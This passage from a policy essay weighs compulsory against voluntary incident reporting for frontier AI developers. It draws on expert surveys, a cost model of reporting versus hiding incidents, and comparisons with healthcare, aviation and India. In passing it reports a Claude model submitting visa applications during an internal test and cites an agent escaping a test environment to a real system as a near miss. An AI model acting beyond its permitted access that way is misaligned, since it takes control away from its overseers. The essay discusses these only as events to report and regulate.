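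The experts rated how desirable and how likely several possible developments were. For example, 86% considered strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought them likely or very likely. Asking only one of these questions would have missed the gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected.

In the second round, 80% of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, which in the survey included technical standards and codes of practice. But Ojanen and colleagues also found that the experts thought softer, voluntary measures were more probable than the enforceable rules they preferred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is one of these softer measures.

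The European experts also emphasised the resources needed for enforcement, which Uuk's respondents had to take for granted. Asked what would keep the AI Act effective as technology changed, 84% said giving the authorities enough resources to enforce it was important, including 67% who called it very important. This was the highest-rated of the six options, well ahead of features of the law itself, such as its risk-based approach.

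Ojanen and colleagues studied broad policy choices, so their results do not rank incident reporting. However, the results show that a panel can want one kind of rule and expect another.

### How the questions compare

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What the experts judged | Whether measures were compulsory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 51 of 92 invited | Whether AI companies should do it | Not specified | 96% supported reporting accidents and near misses |
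| Ojanen and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 29 of 203 invited | Desirability, likelihood and importance | Varied | 80% opposed continued reliance on self-regulation |
| Uuk and colleagues | August 2024 | 76 of 303 invited | Whether it would effectively reduce four risks | Yes, in every case | 70–91% agreed that reporting and information sharing would work |
| Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar | January–February 2025 | 24 US-based experts | Prospects for reducing catastrophic harm, including desirability and feasibility | Varied by category | Incentives to disclose and voluntary standards came first; no published position for mandatory incident disclosure |

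Audits are a better test than incident reporting of how much a survey's question affects the ranking, because RAND's summary indicates roughly where audits ranked. Its panel rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. Yet Uuk's respondents, also assuming the law required them, chose outside audits more often than any other measure for their ten-measure combinations. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that AI companies should commission outside audits.

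The same expert could give all of these answers. As an invented example, suppose an expert believes mandatory audits would reduce a risk by 40% if a government adopted them and ran them well, but sees only a 10% chance of that happening. The expert thinks a voluntary standard would reduce the risk by only 10%, but has a 60% chance of being adopted. Weighted by these chances, audits would reduce the risk by 4% and the standard by 6%. The expert would choose audits if asked which measure works better, and the standard if asked which is more promising. Rankings can therefore reverse without any disagreement about the facts.

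The two surveys also differ in what they mean by "feasible". In Uuk's survey, experts could mark a measure as not feasible if science or engineering was not advanced enough to carry it out properly. Only 2% said this about incident reporting, and no more than 9% said it about any of the 27 measures. RAND's panel judged prospects that depended partly on whether the federal government would act, and a country may have the technology for incident reporting but lack the votes to require it.

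However, feasibility cannot explain the whole difference, because RAND's panel was also uncertain whether most of the measures were desirable. An expert might think a mandatory standard would make AI safer but cost too much or slow useful research. Uuk's survey largely left out these drawbacks. Without RAND's scores for each category, the summary does not show how much of the panel's doubt was about politics and how much was about the measures themselves.

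The kinds of harm each survey covered probably explain little of the difference in their results. RAND asked only about catastrophes, while Uuk's survey also covered bias and damage to democracy. But several of Uuk's respondents thought incident reporting was especially useful against biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which are closer to RAND's subject. If they are right, asking only about catastrophes should lead experts to rate reporting higher.

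Guha and colleagues argue that incident reporting is easier to adopt than audits. If so, reporting should fall less in the rankings than audits do when a survey takes adoption into account. California's experience offers some support, since SB 53 kept incident reporting but dropped the independent audits in SB 1047. RAND's full scores would be a better test if they covered the two measures separately.

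### Several measures under one name

A single item in Uuk's survey covered sharing reports of actual harm, near misses and security incidents, as well as intelligence about cyber threats, with "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". An expert who was keen for companies to warn one another about hackers, but doubted that a regulator could use thousands of near-miss reports, would have had to give one answer for both.

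Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues ran a pilot in which 15 attendees at an AI safety conference rated 37 measures. The pilot listed safety incident reports and security information sharing separately, and neither was among the five highest-rated measures. The paper appears to list the measures in order of rating. If so, incident reports came ninth and information sharing thirteenth.

Combining the two activities may therefore have helped the item reach the top of the main survey. But the pilot was tiny, and different participants answered a slightly different question. The 2023 survey also listed the two activities separately, and both did well. Reporting accidents and near misses averaged 1.72, and sharing security information within the industry averaged 1.49. This suggests that incident reporting was popular on its own.

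Neither survey shows whether experts would require companies to report near misses, because both combined near misses with actual harm. One proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report high-consequence events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but leave near misses and operational failures to voluntary reporting. An expert who supported this plan could have agreed with the reporting item in both surveys while opposing mandatory reporting of near misses.

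RAND's categories may also hide differences between measures. "Incentives to find and disclose risks" could include paying researchers who find faults, protecting them from lawsuits, or setting up a formal programme for passing information to the developer. The 2023 survey covered the first of these, known as bug bounties, separately, and they averaged 1.50, below incident reporting. This suggests that experts liked incident reporting at least as much as a typical disclosure incentive, but the researchers did not say whether either measure would be compulsory.

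### Who answered

The researchers chose whom to invite, so none of the panels was a random sample of experts. People with strong views were probably more willing to reply. Only a quarter of those invited to Uuk's survey completed it, and another 29 people started but did not finish. The survey was long and took place during the August holidays.

People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied, or about six people. Uuk and colleagues accept that they may have missed practical objections from companies. Ojanen's panel also had few responses from industry, with two in the first round and one in the second. Company staff in Schuett's survey also supported incident reporting, which partly addresses this concern. But the researchers chose people with experience in AI safety and governance, whose views may differ from those of company executives or lobbyists.

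The people who designed the surveys may also have had their own views. Three of the researchers behind Uuk's survey, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. They published the exact wording of their questions, so readers can judge it, but they also chose which measures to ask about and whom to ask.

The surveys also involved some of the same people. At least three people answered both the 2023 survey and Uuk's, counting only those who agreed to be named. Schuett reviewed Uuk's paper, and Ojanen, Wei and Heim were among its respondents. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the similar results weaker evidence than if entirely separate groups had reached them.

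### What has changed since RAND asked

RAND surveyed its experts before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws. It published the results on 25 March 2026, nearly three months after California's reporting duty took effect. The panel's doubts about feasibility are therefore about the political situation before those laws passed, though the publication date makes them easy to mistake for a judgement on the current laws.

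State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so the total doesn't measure support for incident reporting. But it does show that doubts about Congress were a poor basis for predicting what the states might do.

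The panel thought comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risks were unlikely within the next five to ten years, and RAND concluded that progress might depend on states and on voluntary action by companies and other organisations. Three states have since made incident reporting compulsory, but Congress has not. An assessment of mandatory reporting based on the RAND study should therefore treat federal and state laws separately, because the panel had good reason to doubt that a federal law would pass, and state laws have proved easier to pass.

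The other surveys are even older, but time affects them differently. A new law can quickly disprove the belief that a measure is politically impossible. Whether incident reporting reduces harm depends more on how companies and regulators behave once the law exists, and there is still little evidence about that. The incidents of 2026 might have made experts more supportive of mandatory reporting but, by exposing gaps in California's law, less confident that it works.

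The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer and larger survey, a Delphi study of 272 experts carried out in late 2025. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey covered which risks are most serious, who is vulnerable and who should deal with them. It did not rank incident reporting against audits or voluntary standards, so it doesn't show whether experts would now order those measures differently from RAND's panel.

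## Why might voluntary schemes be preferred to compulsory reporting?

The main argument for voluntary schemes is that a company holds the facts about its own incidents, and a legal duty to report them may lead it to record less, investigate less carefully or argue that an event does not have to be reported. Critics also object that legal definitions go out of date, that small firms pay proportionately more to comply, and that a legislature has to pass the rules. Some of these objections also apply to voluntary schemes.

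### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a national database of AI incidents could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to succeed.

Companies already respond to this risk after cyberattacks, often by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation, partly because legal privilege can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that investigators are often told to leave out "gratuitous language" about best practices, presumably because a plaintiff could show that the company had not followed them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with lawyers and people who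 work in security and insurance, concluded that worries about confidentiality significantly reduce companies' ability to learn from attacks.

Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, explains that courts have increasingly weakened the legal privilege that protects reports on cyber incidents. A company is more likely to keep a report confidential if outside lawyers hire the investigators, and less likely to if it circulates the report widely. But an engineer who wants to prevent another incident would prefer a frank report that everyone who maintains the system can read.

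Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, disagrees with Thierer. Jeanmarie told Bloomberg Government that a company being sued has to show it acted reasonably, and that it can do so by documenting what it learned from reported incidents and the improvements it made. This argument works for a company that fixed the problem, but a report would weaken the defense of one that filed it and then did nothing. That risk may be a useful incentive to fix problems.

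Lawmakers can also bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but still let them demand the underlying logs and question witnesses. Broader protection could hide too much. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

The risk that reports will be used in lawsuits is a better argument for a legal shield than for making reporting voluntary. Lawmakers can shield compulsory reports as easily as voluntary ones. Without a shield, a voluntary report is just as useful to a plaintiff as a compulsory one, and the company can avoid the risk by not filing it.

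### Duties that reward not looking

A company that must report the incidents it knows about has a reason to look less hard for them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that some developers may test less rigorously if the law makes them reveal what their safety tests find.

There is some evidence of this behaviour in cybersecurity. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels. Interviews can show that this happens but not how often. The lawyers were also worried about lawsuits, which a company faces whether or not reporting is mandatory.

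Regulators can respond by requiring companies to monitor for incidents, as LawAI has proposed for California. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a company has a monitoring system than whether it concealed a particular event.

### A model of the choice between reporting and hiding

A simple model with invented numbers shows how fines, discovery and legal protection affect a company's decision. Suppose a developer knows about an incident that nobody outside has noticed. Reporting it would cost the company L in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the company hides it, there is a probability p that somebody discovers it anyway. The company then bears the same cost L, plus a fine F for failing to report. The expected cost of hiding is p(L + F), so a company that cares only about money reports if

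L < p(L + F).

A small fine gives a company little reason to report an incident that is expensive to admit and easy to hide. Suppose admitting an incident would cost the company $10 million (L) and the chance of discovery if it stays silent is 10% (p). The company reports only if the fine is above $90 million, because a $90 million fine plus the $10 million loss is $100 million, and a 10% chance of losing that equals the $10 million cost of reporting. If the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above about 91%.

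Suppose a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $0.5 million, but a company caught hiding an incident still pays the full amount. With p at 0.1 and a fine of $1 million, hiding costs $1.1 million on average, so the company reports. Without the fine, hiding still costs $1 million on average, so the company would report even under a purely voluntary scheme.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
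|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery, $1 million fine | $10 million | $1.1 million | Hide |
| No safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery, $100 million fine | $10 million | $11 million | Report |
| Safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery, $1 million fine | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | Report |
| Safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery, no fine | $0.5 million | $1 million | Report |
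| Safe harbour, 1% chance of discovery, $1 million fine | $0.5 million | $0.11 million | Hide |

The last row may be the most realistic for an incident that leaves no trace outside the company. With a 1% chance of discovery, the company would report only if the fine were above $40 million, even with the safe harbour.

Another limit of a safe harbour is that it can reduce lawsuits and fines but cannot stop customers from leaving. Suppose $4 million of the original $10 million comes from customers who leave when they hear about the incident. If the report is public, reporting still costs the company at least $4 million, so it hides the incident. In this example the safe harbour works only if the report is confidential, and confidentiality removes the public pressure that made mines and workplaces safer.

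Before a company decides whether to report an incident, it chooses how hard to search for one. Suppose an incident has happened, a thorough search is certain to find it, and the company pays no fine for failing to report an incident it didn't know about. If the company doesn't search, it has a 10% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $1 million. If it searches and there is no safe harbour, it will hide what it finds, at an expected cost of $1.1 million plus the cost of the search. It is therefore better off not searching, even if the search is free.

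With the safe harbour, reporting would cost the company $0.5 million, so it will search if searching costs less than another $0.5 million. A duty to look raises that limit. If a company with no search procedure has a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of not looking rises from $1 million to $1.5 million, and the company will spend up to $1 million on searching.

The model leaves out the benefit of finding a fault early and fixing it, which gives companies a reason to search for faults under any rule. It also assumes that hiding an incident does not make the eventual scandal worse. California suspended Cruise's permits for misrepresenting safety information, which suggests that hiding an incident can make the scandal worse.

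### Definitions that go out of date

To make reporting compulsory, a legislature has to define an incident before it knows how future systems will fail. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in London, describes a "moving boundary" between what counts as an incident and what does not. Some definitions cover only malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended, such as fraud with a faked video. People also disagree about whether gradual effects, such as job losses from automation, can be incidents.

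The organisers of a voluntary scheme can change its scope without waiting for a legislature, and can accept reports of events that fit no category. But they still need definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, limits its information-sharing agreement to three categories so that members receive information they can use.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by defining incidents broadly in the statute and letting an agency update the detailed list. The Future Society recommends broad definitions based on harm, with stricter obligations for more severe events. A voluntary scheme may still adapt faster, but the difference is much smaller if the agency can update the list without a new law.

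### The burden on small firms

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. If a monitoring and reporting system costs $1 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Kolt and colleagues also note that developers may lack the resources to collect and document the information.

Overlapping rules add to the burden of compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a US government count of at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A large company can employ people to work out which rules apply, but at a small company the engineer fixing the fault may also have to fill in the forms.

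Governments can accept one form for several agencies, fund officials to help companies report, or exempt small firms. The frontier AI laws already apply only to developers of models that need enormous computing power, so they cover few small companies. The objection is stronger against a duty on every business that uses AI. Exempting small firms leaves a gap in the regulator's information, because a small company can build or use a dangerous system. A voluntary scheme leaves the same gap if small firms decide that reporting is not worth the trouble.

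### The need for legislation

Companies can start a voluntary scheme as soon as they agree on terms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law. Most governments outside the United States and China have also found softer measures easier. In a survey by Schwab and colleagues, only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

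*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a voluntary federal system. The group says reports on serious risks would give the government data to develop standards while preserving valuable uses of AI.

Legislatures can move quickly, however. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after a discussion draft with its main provisions appeared. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but the three state laws show that compulsory reporting is possible.

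Voluntary schemes may also need legislation. A company can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot stop a customer from using its incident report in court or exempt itself from a regulator's fines. The safe harbour that made voluntary reporting worthwhile in the model would probably require a law or a formal commitment from a regulator.

### Tools that encourage people to come forward

Several voluntary tools give outsiders a reason to report faults. In a bug bounty, a developer says which systems people may test and which kinds of fault it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a fault reports it privately, and the developer checks the report and pays a reward, which is usually larger for more serious faults.

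In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a fault tells the developer first and waits an agreed period before publishing, so that the developer can fix the fault before attackers learn about it. Cybersecurity researchers have used such voluntary systems for decades. The nonprofit MITRE launched its public list of known software vulnerabilities in 1999.

Researchers who test AI models may also need legal protection. Trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions can break its terms of use, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. Under a safe harbour for researchers, the developer promises not to do either if the researcher acts in good faith and follows agreed rules. This is separate from the safe harbour for incident reporting, which protects the company that reports an incident.

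In July 2023, seven leading AI companies told the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. CSET objects that the commitments did not require anyone to inform an independent body. A developer could receive a report, fix the fault and leave other developers exposed to it.

Bug bounties work only where outsiders have access. A researcher using the public version of Claude could not have found out that another Claude model was submitting visa applications during an internal test. But outside experts may find hazards that a developer's staff miss and that have not yet caused an incident. Bug bounties and incident reports therefore collect mostly different information.

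Developers can warn one another too. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, members share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats to their models, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum said this had led to concrete improvements but gave no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear.

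Kolt and colleagues suggest two ways to keep companies in a voluntary scheme. Only developers that contribute information would receive it from others. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. But companies that want to share information may worry that doing so would break competition law. The Future Society recommends antitrust safe harbours, which would let them exchange safety information without this risk.

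### India's separation of reporting from penalties

India plans to keep its national database of AI incidents separate from enforcement. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, said that existing regulators would continue to enforce the law in their own sectors. A bank could in principle report an AI failure to the database without thereby admitting it to the banking regulator, which could still investigate through its own channels.

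The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published by India's technology ministry (MeitY), also propose exchanging legal protection for information. Companies could test new systems in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with reasonable immunity from some laws. As a condition of this immunity, they would have to publish what they tested, which safeguards they used and what risks they observed.

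The database may not be fully separate from enforcement. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says reporting will start as voluntary and free of penalties, but the ministry intends to connect the database to India's cybersecurity agency for critical failures. That agency already expects organisations to report some cyber incidents within six hours. If a voluntary report could lead to questions about a missed deadline, companies would have a reason not to report.

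India's database was still being planned when Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules in July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the country's approach produces more candid reports.

### Whether legal protection increases reporting

Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law kept those reports out of lawsuits. This supports the mechanism in the model, but people do not always do what they say in surveys. A physician deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake is also in a different position from a company with shareholders.

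Pilots have filed very large numbers of reports under aviation's confidential scheme, which gives them limited immunity. But few railway companies joined the US rail regulator's copy of the scheme, so protection may be necessary without being sufficient. Wei and Heim also cite research in which people still feared reprisals when reporting was anonymous. These people may have doubted the promise of anonymity or expected colleagues to recognise the event.

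Some evidence favors compulsory reporting. CSET compares two systems that collected reports of medical errors in New York, and the compulsory one received about 63 times as many. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York over a similar period.

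The true effect of compulsion is probably smaller than the gap suggests. The Joint Commission wanted reports of "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while the state's broader term, "adverse events", may have included many less serious cases. Still, the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

New York also used the reports to analyse cases in which surgeons had operated on the wrong patient or body part, and it introduced new procedures in 2001 as a result. Such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. That fall could easily be chance, but a state with only a handful of voluntary reports might not have identified the problem.

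There was a similar jump in the reporting of car crashes. CSET says that the US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. The agency's first published data under the compulsory order contained 522 crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. The two figures do not measure the effect of compulsion, because an investigation takes far more work than a report and more of these cars were on the road by then, but they do show how little the agency could see before the order.

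None of these studies directly compares legal protection with compulsion. A good test would divide similar companies into three groups, give one legal protection, require another to report, and do both for the third. It would then compare each group's reports with an independent count of incidents, which AI regulators don't have.

### What voluntary schemes miss

Voluntary schemes depend on companies' willingness to report, and those with the most to hide may be the least willing. The Future Society's summary says that companies in purely voluntary systems may systematically under-report serious harms because they fear lawsuits and reputational damage. It also warns that harsh penalties discourage disclosure, and that companies in purely compulsory systems may file poor reports just to comply.

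Selective reporting also prevents anyone from calculating reliable incident rates. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year, and one reports 80 while the other reports five. A customer who compares the totals will conclude that the first is 16 times as dangerous, although the two differ only in how much they report. The second developer may then win customers from the first, which would give the first a reason to report less next year.

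Voluntary reports can reveal a new fault even if they cannot show how common it is, because a single good account may be enough to identify it. In US healthcare, for example, the agency that runs a federal voluntary reporting programme says its database cannot show how common patient safety events are. CSET compares the 103 healthcare providers registered in the programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals.

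A legal duty could reduce what developers lose by reporting honestly. Part of that loss, L in the model, comes from looking worse than competitors that stay silent, and it shrinks if every developer has to report and the regulator checks. Kolt and colleagues describe the same problem for companies, which may not want to expose themselves without assurance that competitors will do the same.

Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. A developer that trusts its own record might therefore prefer compulsory reporting, provided the system also catches its careless competitors.

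### Combining the two, and where near misses belong

CSET proposes a hybrid of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting, in which each part would cover a gap in another. Compulsory reports would give the regulator a more complete record of severe harm, and voluntary ones could reveal new kinds of failure that the law does not mention. CSET also thinks a voluntary option might reduce resistance to the compulsory part.

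All three channels would need the same definitions and reporting form. Otherwise, an agency might count one event three times if the developer, an employee and a customer each reported it. CSET's main example of inconsistent reporting is American healthcare, where states adapted the same list of serious events in different ways, making their data hard to combine.

Compulsory reporting of deaths and other severe harm has broad support, but there is less agreement about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to share these voluntarily. It argues that broad compulsory rules would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings, and that companies will limit what they tell one another if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to obey any such duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But The Future Society, which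 is not an industry body, also recommends voluntary channels for near misses.

GovAI, by contrast, would make near-miss reporting compulsory. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California's law did not require it. But under a voluntary rule, the next company could keep a similar event to itself, and other developers might learn about the weakness only after an attack had hurt somebody.

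Supporters of voluntary and compulsory reporting disagree partly about how companies would behave. If developers would volunteer nearly all their important near misses, compulsory reporting would add paperwork and some fear of penalties but reveal little more. If they would volunteer only the ones that outsiders were likely to discover, a voluntary scheme would miss the events that the regulator can't learn about any other way. Under the model, the second outcome seems more likely for internal incidents, because p is low, unless reporting costs the company almost nothing.

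Lawmakers could also require reports of a few observable kinds of near miss, such as an agent reaching a real system from a test environment, and leave reporting of the rest voluntary.

A regulator can require developers to report near misses without punishing them for the near misses. For example, it could fine a developer for concealing an escape from a test environment but promise not to fine it for the escape itself. In the model, developers would then lose less by reporting and more by hiding.
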